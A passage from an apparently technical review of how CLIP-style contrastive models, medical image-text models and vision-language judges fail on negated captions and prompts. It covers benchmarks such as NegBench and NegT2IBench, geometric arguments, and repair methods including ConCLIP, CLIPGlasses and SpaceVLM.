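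Alhamoud and colleagues also report that larger models do no better. They compared three sizes of CLIP, from 86 million to 632 million parameters, and two newer contrastive models, SigLIP and AIMV2. In the appendix totals, however, the largest CLIP scores 32% on COCO and 38% on VOC2007, against 24% and 27% for the smallest, though the smallest does best on the synthetic images. The appendix also lists the original CLIP at 16% on COCO instead of 39%. Size clearly doesn't solve the problem, since 38% is a poor score on four-option questions, but these figures don't support the claim that it makes no difference. LLaVA, which connects CLIP's image network to a large language model, did far better on the same questions, so the image network is probably not the main obstacle.

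CLIP scores higher on tests that use minimal pairs, two inputs that differ only in the point under test. Park and colleagues tested it on photographs of faces, with pairs of captions that differed only in the word "not", so that one caption might affirm that the person has glasses on and the other deny it. It averaged 60.8% over 40 attributes, where guessing gives 50%. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) used pairs such as "There are no giraffes" and "There are some giraffes", and CLIP chose correctly 68.6% of the time.

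These results are consistent with the 3% and the 11.2%. In a minimal pair, both captions name the same object, so its contribution to the two scores largely cancels and even a slight effect of "no" can decide which caption scores higher. When the captions name different objects, or the pictures contain different objects, the effect of the noun outweighs that of "no". A developer who uses CLIP to choose between two captions for one image may therefore find that it handles "no" tolerably well, but would be wrong to expect the same when using CLIP as a reward for an image generator.

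### Two medical models and one finding

For NegBench, Alhamoud and colleagues tested two medical contrastive models on chest X-rays. The control question had two options, "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image shows Atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung). The negation question replaced the second option with "This image does not show Lung Opacity". Accuracy was lower on the negation question, by 15.8 points for BioMedCLIP and 33.2 points for CONCH.

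CONCH's larger number is less relevant here. The model was built for pathology images of tissue under a microscope, so it is an odd choice for reading chest X-rays. BioMedCLIP is a fairer candidate because it was trained on 15 million image-text pairs from across the biomedical sciences.

The test also covers only one finding, with 690 examples for each question. The control question is ambiguous because a partly collapsed lung can itself cause an opacity.

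The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. A model that ignores "not" can't tell the two options in the negation question apart, so it should score around 50%. The size of its drop then depends on its control score, and CONCH's larger drop may only mean that it scored higher on the control question.

The result shows that a medical contrastive model can fail a simple question about polarity, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how often a model trained on radiology reports would fail. A lack of negation in the training data couldn't explain such a model's failures, because radiologists write "no" constantly.

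### Does the geometry rule out a correct score?

Kang and colleagues argue that no contrastive model that scores by cosine similarity could represent negation properly, however well it was trained.

Their argument concerns a simplified world with a list of clearly distinct objects. Let i(x) be the vector for a picture of object x, t(x) the vector for its name, and t(¬x) the vector for "not x". All have length 1, so the product of two vectors is their cosine. Basic matching has to work first: a picture of a dog must be closer to "dog" than to "cat". Negation then adds three conditions, which Kang and colleagues number 4.1 to 4.3:

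- **4.1:** t(x) · t(¬x) < t(y) · t(¬x). "Dog" must be less similar to "no dog" than "cat" is.
- **4.2:** i(x) · t(¬x) < i(x) · t(y). A dog picture must match "no dog" less well than it matches "cat".
- **4.3:** t(x) · t(y) < t(¬x) · t(¬y). "Dog" and "cat" must be less similar than "no dog" and "no cat".

The reason for 4.3 is that a picture of a bird fits both "no dog" and "no cat", while no picture of a single object fits both "dog" and "cat".

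The obvious candidate is t(¬x) = −t(x), which makes "no dog" point in the opposite direction from "dog". If we assume that a picture of an object has the same vector as its name, then "no dog" has a cosine of −1, the lowest possible, with both "dog" and the dog picture. This satisfies 4.1 and 4.2. It fails 4.3, which requires (−t(x)) · (−t(y)) to be smaller than t(x) · t(y), because the minus signs cancel and the two products are equal.

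This tie wouldn't harm a judge, because Condition 4.3 compares two texts, while a judge only compares a picture with a text. Under this candidate, a dog picture scores −1 for "no dog" and every other picture scores higher, which is the ranking a generator needs. So even if the theorem holds, it doesn't imply that a contrastive judge must score "no dog" incorrectly.

The proof also has a gap. In their supplement, Kang and colleagues spread the M objects as evenly as possible, so that any two have a cosine of −1/(M − 1) and all the vectors sum to zero. They then require a dog picture to score lower on "no dog" than any other picture does. To find a vector that achieves this, they maximize the total score of the other pictures minus the score of the dog picture. Because all the vectors sum to zero, the other pictures' vectors sum to −i(x), so the quantity to maximize is −2 t(¬x) · i(x). This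 is largest when t(¬x) = −i(x), which leads to the tie in 4.3.

But the requirement was only that the dog picture score lower than the others. It didn't ask for the widest possible margin, and many other vectors also meet it. One of them uses an extra axis, n, at right angles to all the object vectors. The setup leaves room for such an axis, because it allows no more objects than dimensions, and M evenly spread vectors that add up to zero occupy only M − 1 dimensions. Set t(¬x) = (n − t(x))/√2, so that "no dog" points partly away from "dog" and partly along the new axis. With three objects, a dog, a cat and a bird, the cosines are as follows:

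| Condition | With t(¬x) = −t(x) | With t(¬x) = (n − t(x))/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1: "dog" and "no dog" < "cat" and "no dog" | −1 < 0.50, met | −0.71 < 0.35, met |
| 4.2: dog picture and "no dog" < dog picture and "cat" | −1 < −0.50, met | −0.71 < −0.50, met |
| 4.3: "dog" and "cat" < "no dog" and "no cat" | −0.50 = −0.50, not met | −0.50 < 0.25, met |

The tilted vectors meet all three conditions, and the same construction works for any larger number of objects. Basic matching is unaffected because the object vectors are unchanged. The argument therefore fails to show that cosine scoring rules out negation, at least for the single objects it covers. Kang and colleagues make separate arguments about colors and spatial relations, which this counterexample doesn't address.

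A milder limit remains. "No dog" is true of every picture without a dog, but its vector can't have a cosine near 1 with all of them, because one vector can't be close to a cat, a bird and a truck when those are far from each other. Kang and colleagues recognize this and deliberately ask for less. In the table's example, a cat picture scores 1 for "cat" but only 0.35 for "no dog", although it satisfies both prompts perfectly. This difference would distort an average over many prompts or a fixed pass mark. It wouldn't distort GRPO in the same way, since GRPO compares pictures only with others for the same prompt.

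Brody (2023), in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning*, gave an earlier impossibility proof with much stricter requirements. Every true description must have a cosine of exactly 1 with the picture, and every false one exactly −1, which is more exact than anyone needs a judge to be. "A dog or a cat" is true of both a dog picture and a cat picture, so both pictures must point in the same direction as that text, and therefore as each other. But "a dog" is true of only one of them, so it would need a different cosine with each, which is impossible if they point in the same direction. Brody calls this a limiting case and leaves open what happens when a cosine close to 1 is good enough.

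### Where "no" goes inside CLIP

If the geometry allows a correct score, the score still depends on how much information about the word "no" CLIP's text network preserves. Quantmeyer and colleagues traced this information through the network's 12 layers. They ran the network on "There are no giraffes" and stored the internal values for every word at every layer. Then they ran it on "There are some giraffes", replaced the values at one position and one layer with the stored ones, and measured how much of the difference between the two sentences' scores this restored. A position that restores most of the difference must be carrying the negation at that layer.

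Up to layer 3, only the position of "no" had much effect. At layer 4 the effect moved to the last two positions in the sentence, and from layer 8 on it was concentrated in the last one, from which CLIP takes its text vector. Layer 4 also contains an attention head (a component that passes information between positions) that responds strongly to "no". So the negation reaches the end of the network, at least in the cases traced.

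Those 153 of the 490 examples were the clear successes. The attention heads responded to "no" just as strongly when CLIP chose the wrong caption, so their response can't explain its mistakes. The size of the object mattered more. When Quantmeyer and colleagues kept only pictures in which the object filled at least a tenth of the frame, accuracy rose to 85%. Some of CLIP's apparent trouble with "no" in this test may therefore be trouble detecting objects that appear small in the picture.

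Sammani and colleagues tested whether negation has a consistent direction in CLIP's internal values. They took 4,000 captions, had a language model write a negated version of each, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds apart. At layer 4, it was right at least 99% of the time in all three versions of CLIP they tried. But the classifier can succeed by detecting that a caption contains a negation, without identifying the object that the negation applies to.

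Their next experiment gives better evidence. Without retraining CLIP, they shifted its internal values for each negated query slightly along the direction defined by the classifier's weights, at every layer. They tested this on 900 short queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". The share of top results that showed the right scene without the forbidden object, as judged by a vision-language model, rose from 44.9% to 54.3%.

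The push therefore changes which pictures CLIP prefers, mostly for the better. Sammani and colleagues used the strength that worked best, though, and stronger pushes made the results worse. In a second test, on unusual scenes such as a giraffe indoors, the success rate rose from 60% to 80%, but that is just two more successes in ten queries.

Alshehri and colleagues investigated why negation has so little effect on the score. They split the vector for "no dog" into a part that lies along the vector for "a dog" and a remainder at right angles to it. The part along "a dog" favors pictures with dogs. When they ranked photographs by the remainder alone, those without the object ranked higher 68% of the time, compared with about 12% for the whole vector. The remainder corresponds to the third coordinate in the beach example, except that real pictures have a small component in that direction. CLIP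 therefore encodes some useful information about "no", but the noun has a larger effect on the score.

Multiplying the remainder before scoring raised the success rate from 12% to about 66%, still far below CLIP's 88% success rate at recognizing that an object is present. The contrastive score therefore misses negation partly because it doesn't use the encoded signal, and partly because that signal is itself rather poor.

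For "neither a dog nor a cat", the remainder ranked the correct photographs higher only 17% of the time, so amplifying it can't help. With the ordinary score, photographs containing neither object didn't have the highest average for any of the pairs tested.

Colors show a similar split. According to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), CLIP treats "an orange square and a blue triangle" as an unordered set of words when it matches text with pictures, but not when it processes text or pictures alone.

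Alshehri and colleagues conclude that the scoring rule is the main bottleneck and that retraining the networks is unlikely to fix it. The tilted vectors are a counterexample for a single negated object. Cosine scoring can rank pictures correctly for "no dog" if training turns the text vector far enough away from "dog". Turning it that far would have done very little to reduce CLIP's training loss.

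## Attempts to teach contrastive models negation

Some researchers have tried to move CLIP's text embedding of "no dog" away from that of "dog" by training the text network further on captions that contain negations. Others leave CLIP's networks unchanged and calculate the score differently.

### Retraining on negated captions

Jaisidh Singh and colleagues built ConCLIP by retraining CLIP's text network on about 188,000 images. Each image came with a negated caption for the model to reject, so ignoring the negation raised the loss. ConCLIP scored 99.7% on new examples from the same dataset, but Xiao and colleagues reported that it scored 25.7% on NegBench's questions about COCO photographs, where guessing gives 25%.

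Alhamoud and colleagues found a likely reason when they plotted the text vectors of 48 captions for each of several objects, half of them affirmative and half negated. ConCLIP separated affirmative from negated captions, but it placed the negated ones close together regardless of the object they named. "No dog" and "no lamp" therefore get almost the same vector. Hybrid captions, which affirm one thing and deny another, also collapsed toward a single point, so a judge built on ConCLIP could miss the desk in "a desk without a lamp". Alhamoud and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training captions, which all follow one sentence pattern.

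They wanted more varied wording in their own training data. They started from CC12M, a collection of about 10 million web images with captions. A language model listed the objects in each caption and suggested others that would fit the scene, and an object detector checked which of them were in the picture. The language model then wrote two sets of new captions. In the first set, every caption is true and mentions an absent object. The second set gives each image one true caption and three false ones, and the model is trained to pick the true one. This provides near-identical captions of opposite polarity, which CLIP's original batches lacked.

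The results for CLIP on COCO were as follows:

| Further training | Right image in top five, negated captions | Right caption out of four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original CC12M captions | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Negated captions | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Negated captions and four-way choices | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Training on negated captions raised retrieval by 9.8 points, the "10%" in the paper's abstract. But training on the original captions, without added negation, raised it by 6.5 points, so only about a third of the gain is due to the negated wording. The multiple-choice gain is better evidence that the negated wording helps, because training on the original captions lowered that score.

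NegCLIP had the largest multiple-choice gain, rising 27.6 points from 28.6% to 56.2%. Alhamoud and colleagues round this to 28% in their abstract but write 40% in their introduction. No gain is close to 40 points, although CLIP's rise from 39.2% to 54.4% is a relative increase of 39%.

The test photographs come from different collections than the training images, so the models did not simply memorize pictures. The wording is a weaker test of generalization, because the same language model rephrased both the training and test captions, and the four-way training task closely resembles the four-way test questions.

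Park and colleagues also retrained CLIP's text network on captions to which a language model had added negations, and called the result NegationCLIP. They did not test it on NegBench, but *SpaceVLM* (Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi, 2025) did. The training did not carry over to that benchmark's COCO questions, where NegationCLIP chose the right caption 29.8% of the time, compared with 41.4% for an unmodified CLIP of the same size.

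### Changing the score

CLIPGlasses, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps CLIP's ordinary score and subtracts a penalty:

score = s(image, caption) − λ · max[s(image, denied object), 0].

One small network estimates the negated object's vector from the caption, and another sets λ, a number between 0 and 1. A classifier turns off the penalty when the caption contains no negation.

The invented beach vectors from the previous section show how this works. For "a beach with no dog", the picture with the dog scored 0.80 and the empty beach scored 0.64. For "a dog", they score 0.60 and 0. Setting λ to 0.5 lowers the picture with the dog to 0.50 and leaves the empty beach at 0.64, so the empty beach now correctly ranks first. Any λ above about 0.27 produces the same ranking.

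CLIPGlasses scored 96.6% on ConCLIP's dataset after training on it, but only 34.5% on NegBench's COCO questions. It is unclear whether that improves on CLIP, because NegBench reports 39% for CLIP in its main results and 16% in its appendix. The score that Xiao and colleagues give for NegCLIP matches the appendix. CLIPGlasses did little harm to CLIP's other abilities. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming objects, was 53.3%, compared with 53.9% for CLIP and 51.0% for ConCLIP.

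Xiao and colleagues also found that λ was highest for "no" and lowest for "may not be". A penalty that shrinks as the wording becomes less certain could be useful for radiology reports, but they tested it only on everyday captions and did not check whether the scores were appropriate for captions that express uncertainty.

SpaceVLM first has a language model split the caption into what it affirms and what it denies, here "a photo of a desk" and "a photo of a lamp". CLIP turns each part into a vector, e_a and e_n, with an angle θ between them. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues then look for the region within an angle α of the desk vector but more than α from the lamp vector, and use the middle of that region to score pictures:

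d = [sin(α + θ/2) · e_a − sin(α − θ/2) · e_n] / sin θ.

This vector lies at an angle of α − θ/2 from the desk vector, on the side away from the lamp vector. If θ is 30° and α is 23°, which is within the range they recommend, that angle is 8°. If θ is more than twice α, the vector lies on the lamp side instead. This is probably rare, since CLIP's text vectors tend to lie close together.

Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues argue that no single vector can separate cat pictures from all others, and they present SpaceVLM as a way around this limit, although it also ends up scoring pictures with a single vector. Their proof shows only that a vector can't give a clearly positive score to an unlimited variety of other pictures. A vector could still separate the two groups by giving the other pictures zero and cats a negative score, as the vector opposite to "cat" would if the other pictures were unrelated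 to cats.

Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, also split the caption, using a small text model trained on about 182,000 synthetic examples. For "a kitchen with no toaster", they match the picture with "a kitchen" and then lower or raise the score depending on how strongly CLIP detects a toaster.

When the caption is only "no toaster", nothing affirmative remains to match. In that case, the method measures the evidence e for a toaster in the whole picture and in 13 smaller sections of it, and scores the caption as 2c − e, where c is the boundary between typical scores for present and absent objects. With c at 0.267, "no toaster" scores 0.234 when the evidence for a toaster is 0.30, and 0.334 when it is 0.20.

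For a single denied object, this reverses the order in which CLIP would rank pictures for "a toaster". In the comparison by Alshehri and colleagues, reversal alone would have raised CLIP's success rate on negated captions from 11.2% to 88%, the rate for affirmative ones.

Kang and colleagues propose dense similarity maps, which need no such split. They compare every word or word fragment of the caption with every patch of the picture, rather than using one vector for the whole caption and one for the whole picture. They then train a small two-layer network to turn the resulting grid of cosines into a score.

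### How the repairs compare

Pokhrel and colleagues collected NegBench scores for most of these methods, all for questions with four captions:

| Method | COCO, all questions | COCO, true caption only denies | VOC2007, all questions | VOC2007, true caption only denies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 39.2% | 6.6% | 37.9% | 3.0% |
| ConCLIP | 24.4% | 32.9% | 38.2% | 23.2% |
| CLIP with NegBench's training data | 54.2% | 33.2% | 60.1% | 31.7% |
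| Dense similarity maps | 48.6% | 6.6% | 49.0% | 5.4% |
| SpaceVLM | 66.3% | 71.8% | 81.1% | 84.2% |
| Negation Through Affirmation, each caption scored alone | 70.3% | 68.1% | 81.0% | 71.3% |
| Negation Through Affirmation, captions scored together | 78.7% | 84.5% | 91.5% | 94.2% |

Dense similarity maps raise the overall score but barely change accuracy on captions that only deny something, so their gain comes from captions that affirm something. Even after training on 70 million synthetic captions, CLIP gets only about a third of the denials right. Methods that split the caption do far better because CLIP only has to recognize objects, while separate software interprets the negation.

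That software can make the same kind of scope errors as NegEx. On annotated captions, Pokhrel and colleagues' text model correctly classified captions as affirming, denying or both 95% of the time. It marked the exact denied phrase only 46% of the time, although many of its other answers overlapped with the correct phrase. A scope error in "a desk with a lamp without a shade" could lead to a penalty for the lamp.

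The splitting methods also depend on the benchmark more than their descriptions suggest. Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues call SpaceVLM training-free, but they trained its language model on small parts of NegBench's COCO and VOC2007 data and tuned α separately for each dataset. On NegBench's video questions, which were not in that training data, accuracy on pure denials rose from 15.6% to only 34.0%. Those questions also deny actions, such as walking, so unfamiliar data may not be the only reason accuracy stayed low. Pokhrel and colleagues trained their text model on other captions, but they chose the strength of the toaster adjustment using COCO retrieval, after looking at several of the other tests.

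The highest scores in the table are of no use for judging generated images. Pokhrel and colleagues got them by letting the method see all four captions and compare the evidence for each object with the average for all the objects the captions mention. An image generator works from one prompt, so there are no other captions to compare. Accuracy also fell by 9 to 16 points when they offered six or eight captions instead of four, though some of that drop may reflect harder questions.

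Retrieval looks closer to a judge's task, since it compares many pictures with one caption. With the original CLIP, the full method put the right COCO photograph first for 33.3% of negated captions, up from 25.0%. Pokhrel and colleagues traced where the gain came from:

| Scoring method | Right photograph ranked first |
|---|---|
| Full caption | 25.0% |
| Denied part deleted | 29.4% |
| Denied part deleted, ranks averaged over two phrasings | 31.7% |
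| Same, with an adjustment for the denied object | 33.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from deleting the negated phrase and rephrasing the rest better. If a judge deletes "without a lamp", nothing in the remaining text favors a desk without a lamp over a desk with one. Only the last step distinguishes the two, and it adds 1.5 points on photographs and 0.2 on videos, where the effect could be chance. Retrieval can therefore improve a lot even if the score hardly responds to the negated object.

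Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues ran a test with an image generator, GALIP, but used the repaired vector as its input, not as a reward. On 107 negated prompts taken from Park and colleagues, a vision-language model checked whether each picture showed the requested object and left out the excluded one. The share that did both was 27.3% with CLIP's ordinary vector, 44.5% with the vector from NegationCLIP's text network and 59.7% with SpaceVLM's. With ConCLIP's vector, 68.3% of the pictures left out the excluded object but only 27.7% showed the requested one, as one would expect if hybrid captions had collapsed.

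None of these experiments used a repaired model as a reward. The useful test for that purpose is whether the model scores pictures without the lamp higher than otherwise similar pictures with it. Subtracting evidence for a lamp from the score should help, but Pokhrel and colleagues warn that weak evidence can also mean that an object is small or partly hidden, so a generator trained on such a score might learn to hide the lamp behind the desk instead of leaving it out.

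### Chest X-rays

SpaceVLM raised BioMedCLIP's accuracy on NegBench's lung opacity question from 45.5% to 67.4%. In the example Alhamoud and colleagues print, the affirmative caption is the true one. If that holds throughout the test, a model could get every question right by giving a lower score to any caption containing "not", so the gain is little evidence of skill at reading X-rays.

Ko and Park built a harder test, CXR-Align, from reports in the MIMIC collection and a second public collection, Open-I. They make a false report in four steps:

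1. A language model rewrites the report so that each sentence covers one finding, and removes comparisons with earlier X-rays.
2. CheXbert lists the findings that the report affirms, and the software picks one at random, such as edema (here, fluid in the lungs).
3. The language model deletes every sentence about that finding.
4. The software inserts a denial, such as "No edema is seen", at the beginning, middle or end.

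The tested model receives the X-ray and must choose the original report over the false one. In a second task, the alternative is the report from step 3, which omits the finding but doesn't deny it. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on both tasks.

Ko and Park trained a contrastive model on MIMIC reports, first in the ordinary way and then with hard negatives (wrong answers that closely resemble the right one), which were false reports of the same kind. Their full method also gives partial credit for clinically similar reports from other patients, which addresses the problem of stock sentences. It adds information from RadGraph as well.

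| Training | MIMIC, finding denied | MIMIC, finding deleted | Open-I, finding denied | Open-I, finding deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4% | 72.4% | 62.7% | 62.6% |
| With hard negatives | 97.3% | 71.7% | 96.7% | 62.3% |
| Full method | 96.5% | 80.1% | 96.4% | 73.8% |

The jump to 97% was so large that Ko and Park suspected the model had learned a shortcut, spotting unnatural denials without checking the X-ray. Hard negatives alone did not improve performance on the deletion task, which supports this suspicion. The gain carries over to another collection, Open-I, but the inserted denials in training and in both tests come from the same few templates. Inserting a true denial into a report would be a good control, because a model that relies on the shortcut would also score that report lower.

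The results for individual findings support the same conclusion. Even after training, accuracy was below average for pneumothorax, effusion, consolidation, pneumonia and an enlarged middle of the chest. It was highest for fractures, support devices and the less common abnormalities of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. Ko and Park suggest that denials of these easier findings are rarer in the training reports. A model could then reject "No fracture is seen" because the sentence is unusual, but this would not work for "No pneumothorax is seen", which is among the most common sentences in radiology. Pneumothorax and effusion are also the findings that radiologists most need to rule out.

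Another of their experiments used short statements instead of whole reports. For each of 1,915 cases, the model chose between "There is" and "There is no" for a finding that was present, and again for one that was absent. The full method got both right in 34.4% of cases, compared with 23.3% for the best earlier model. It correctly denied 1,720 of the absent findings but also denied 1,195 of the present ones. Used as a reward, this score could favor reports that deny real disease.

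*Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning* (Vu and Sheshappanavar, 2026) is a much smaller study that retrained the contrastive model from CheXagent, a Stanford system for interpreting chest X-rays. It covered only pleural effusion, with 230 training images and 70 test images from Open-I, half of them showing an effusion. The model retrieved ten X-rays for each of 99 prompts. Before retraining, it often returned X-rays with an effusion when the prompt specified no effusion.

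Ordinary contrastive training of the text network improved accuracy by about 10% on prompts with a negation. This training treats each prompt as a mismatch for every other X-ray in the batch. As with stock sentences, some of these mismatches are false, and they are especially common when the prompts cover only one finding, because "no pleural effusion" is true of about half the X-rays. Vu and Sheshappanavar then adapted ConCLIP's method, pairing each X-ray and prompt with an X-ray and prompt of the opposite kind, and the improvement grew to nearly 15%.

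Both versions did slightly worse on purely affirmative prompts, though the drop was smaller with the ConCLIP method. Vu and Sheshappanavar don't give a figure for the drop, so a hospital can't compare it with the gain. They tested both natural phrasing and structured prompts, but only for one finding and on one collection of X-rays. Neither they nor Ko and Park used their retrained models to reward a report generator.

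## Preference reward models and question-answering judges on negated requirements

Most of the tests so far had a model choose between captions or search a collection of photographs. For NegT2IBench, Elfatairy and colleagues tested judges on the task developers use them for, scoring generated images against a prompt. They ran eight question-answering judges and six metrics that don't use questions, including ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, on the same 600 images.

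### The images and the human labels

Each prompt contains up to two positive statements and up to two negated ones. The negation applies to a color or material ("a non-wooden bench") or to a relation between two objects ("the backpack is not above the parking meter"). Every object named in a prompt has to appear in the image, so there is no prompt like "a desk without a lamp".

Three people from a pool of 36 labeled each image. They answered one positively worded yes-or-no question for each object and each statement. For the non-wooden bench, they were asked whether there was a bench and whether it was wooden, and the correct answers were "yes" and "no". The majority decided each answer. An image counted as correct only if it met every requirement, and 34.3% of the images did. Each image also received a graded score, the share of requirements it met.

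Cohen's kappa measures how well a judge's yes-or-no verdicts agree with the human ones, after correcting for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of verdicts that match, and p_e is the share that would match if the judge and the people accepted images at their usual rates but independently of each other.

For example, Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in its best setup accepted 169 images that people accepted and rejected 362 that people rejected. It wrongly accepted 32 and wrongly rejected 37. Its verdicts match people's on 531 of 600 images, so p_o is 0.885. The judge accepts 33.5% of the images and people accept 34.3%, so p_e is 0.335 × 0.343 + 0.665 × 0.657, or 0.552. Kappa is then 0.333 / 0.448 = 0.743, which Elfatairy and colleagues write as 74.3. A judge that rejected every image would agree with people on 65.7% of the images, but its kappa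 would be 0.

Kendall's tau measures how well a judge's ranking agrees with the graded human scores. It is the number of image pairs that the judge puts in the same order as people do, minus the number it puts in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs, with a correction for ties. On the same scale of 100, identical rankings give 100, unrelated rankings about 0 and reversed rankings −100. Tau needs no pass mark, so it also works for a score like CLIP's cosine similarity, which has no natural boundary between correct and incorrect.

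### Scores that ask no questions

The table shows tau for prompts that make a single statement, and for all the images together.

| Judge | One positive statement | One negated statement | All 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 38.5 | −1.3 | 13.1 |
| NegationCLIP | 29.4 | 2.9 | 16.6 |
| ImageReward | 20.5 | −11.1 | 18.6 |
| PickScore | 49.1 | −1.9 | 27.7 |
| HPSv2 | 38.3 | 20.7 | 22.3 |
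| Qwen3-VL-32B, asked about the whole prompt | 46.4 | 57.0 | 48.6 |
| One annotator against the other two | 79.1 | 88.1 | 71.1 |

The sixth score, BLIPScore, compares image and text vectors as CLIPScore does and had the lowest tau on negated statements, −22.2. Across all six scores, tau ranged from 20.5 to 49.1 for one positive statement and from −22.2 to 20.7 for one negated statement.

Each single-statement figure is based on only 90 images, and each figure for the more complex prompts on 70. A typical 95% interval is 32 points wide. HPSv2's drop could therefore be due to chance, but the drops for PickScore, CLIPScore and ImageReward are too large for that. The images for negated prompts weren't harder to rank, since annotators agreed more on them and Qwen3-VL-32B also did slightly better on them.

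On negated statements, PickScore does no better than CLIPScore, so retraining on human choices doesn't seem to have fixed the weakness. ImageReward does no better either, despite its cross-attention, so compressing the prompt into one vector can't be the whole explanation. People also choose images partly for their looks rather than only for correctness, which may be another part of it. Training on negated captions barely helps, as NegationCLIP scores only about four points higher than CLIPScore on these statements.

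Tau need not be strongly negative even if these scores ignore "non-", because the graded human score also counts whether the bench is there. A judge that rewards benches therefore gets some credit, even if it prefers wooden ones.

This also explains why longer prompts can hide the problem. With one positive and one negated statement, PickScore recovers to 41.7 and ImageReward to 29.9. With two negated statements and no positive one, all six scores lie between −0.6 and 17.1. A developer who tests a reward on mixed prompts may see respectable agreement that comes mostly from the positive statements.

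Negation doesn't explain all of the low agreement. Over all the prompts, PickScore reaches 56.6 on color but only 11.2 on material and 10.6 on whether objects are near each other or far apart. Tau also compares images made for different prompts, whereas GRPO compares images made for the same one. A score that runs high for some prompts and low for others can therefore lower tau without distorting GRPO's comparisons. But these prompt-level differences can't easily explain the drop from positive to negated statements, because both figures involve comparisons across prompts.

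### The same question in three forms

Elfatairy and colleagues questioned each vision-language model in three ways. They asked about the whole prompt at once, asked separate questions in the annotators' positive wording ("Is the bench wooden?"), and repeated the separate questions with the negated statements in negated form ("Is the bench non-wooden?"). With separate questions, an image passes only if every answer is right.

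The first three columns of figures give kappa. The last column gives the share of negated statements for which the judge gave different answers for "wooden" and "non-wooden". The two answers should always differ.

| Judge | Whole prompt | Separate, positive wording | Separate, negated wording | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.2 | 74.3 | 66.5 | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.2 | 69.7 | 54.1 | 62.1% |
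| InternVL3.5-38B | 48.4 | 69.5 | 52.6 | 51.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.3 | 69.0 | 50.2 | 58.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 25.2 | 59.7 | 41.8 | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2 | 52.8 | 44.3 | 40.7% |
| VQAScore | 33.6 | 49.9 | 48.6 | 80.0% |
| mPLUG | 7.9 | 16.0 | 10.1 | 46.3% |

Asking about each requirement separately raises Qwen3-VL-32B's kappa by 26 points, but negation explains at most part of that gain. With separate questions, the judge also doesn't have to combine several requirements, and it answers the same questions the annotators did. When the prompt made a single statement, the whole-prompt question worked no worse for a negated statement than for a positive one.

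The comparison between the two sets of separate questions is cleaner because only the wording of the negated statements changes. Agreement falls for every judge, by 1.3 to 18.8 points, and the drop can be large even for a big model (16.9 points for InternVL3.5-38B). However, "non-wooden" is an unusual word, and the drop might be smaller with more natural phrasing.

VQAScore, an 11-billion-parameter judge designed for scoring generated images, flips its answers most reliably when a requirement is negated, and its performance drops the least. Its kappa is still only about 50, because consistent answers can both be wrong, as when a judge answers "no" to "wooden" and "yes" to "non-wooden" for a wooden bench. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly repeats its first answer. A consistent judge's probabilities of "yes" to a question and its negation should add up to 1, but the sum is off by an average of 0.59 for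 Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.16 for VQAScore.

The direction of a judge's errors depends on which answer it tends to repeat. Qwen3-VL-8B caught 84.0% of the violations of negated statements with positive wording but only 36.4% with negated wording, because it too often agreed that a wooden bench was non-wooden. InternVL3.5-38B fell from 88.0% to 43.2%, and Qwen3-VL-32B from 80.0% to 57.6%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B tends to repeat "no" instead. With negated wording, it caught 95.6% of the violations but recognized only 26.4% of the images that obeyed the prompt. Used as rewards, the first three judges would often accept wooden benches when the prompt forbids wood, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B would withhold the reward from most benches correctly made of another material.

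People also agree less on negated statements. All three annotators gave the same answer for 70.2% of them, compared with 88.3% of the affirmative items. Elfatairy and colleagues take this to mean that negation is harder for people too, but the annotators never had to answer a negated question. The pictures may be more ambiguous, for instance if a generator makes a "non-red" cup reddish brown. The affirmative group also includes the questions about whether each object is present, which are probably the easiest.

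With positive wording, Qwen3-VL-32B reaches a kappa of 60.7 on the negated statements alone, about the same as one annotator measured against the other two (59.7), so these labels are of little use for detecting a better judge.

NegT2IBench's own evaluator scores images with object detectors and geometric rules instead of questions, so misread questions can't cause errors. It reaches a kappa of 72.0 and a tau of 65.1 with only 1.24 billion parameters. But some of its thresholds were set using 140 of the 600 labeled images, so the comparison with the other judges slightly favors it.

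The results also bear on the experiments by Sammani and colleagues, who steered CLIP toward negation and used Qwen3-VL models to judge whether it had worked. They assumed that such models answer simple yes-or-no questions reliably. Elfatairy and colleagues object that judges of this kind lose up to 18.8 points of kappa on negated wording. That loss doesn't apply to Sammani and colleagues, who used positive wording by asking whether the forbidden object was present. The relevant figure is the error rate on negated statements, which is about 20% even for the 32-billion-parameter model with positive wording. However, questions about whole objects may be easier than questions about colors and positions, and Sammani and colleagues got similar results from three sizes of judge.

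### What the language model contributes

LLaVA does much better than CLIP on NegBench's four-caption questions, probably largely because its language model learned from ordinary text, where negation is common, and processes the image and question together. The comparison somewhat favors LLaVA, because it was given all four captions at once, while CLIP scored each one separately.

A language model doesn't remove the problem, however. For *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o negate 7,379 questions from existing tests. "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?", with one right and one wrong answer to choose from. The accuracy of 20 open models fell by an average of 29.7 points on the negated questions. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. People scored 89% on a sample of 100 questions, and most of their errors were on questions that required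 specialist knowledge.

A simple calculation shows what 72.7% means. Suppose a model answers the plain question correctly with probability a and takes account of the "not" with probability q. When it overlooks the "not", it is right only if it would have got the plain question wrong. Its accuracy on the negated question is then

q · a + (1 − q) · (1 − a).

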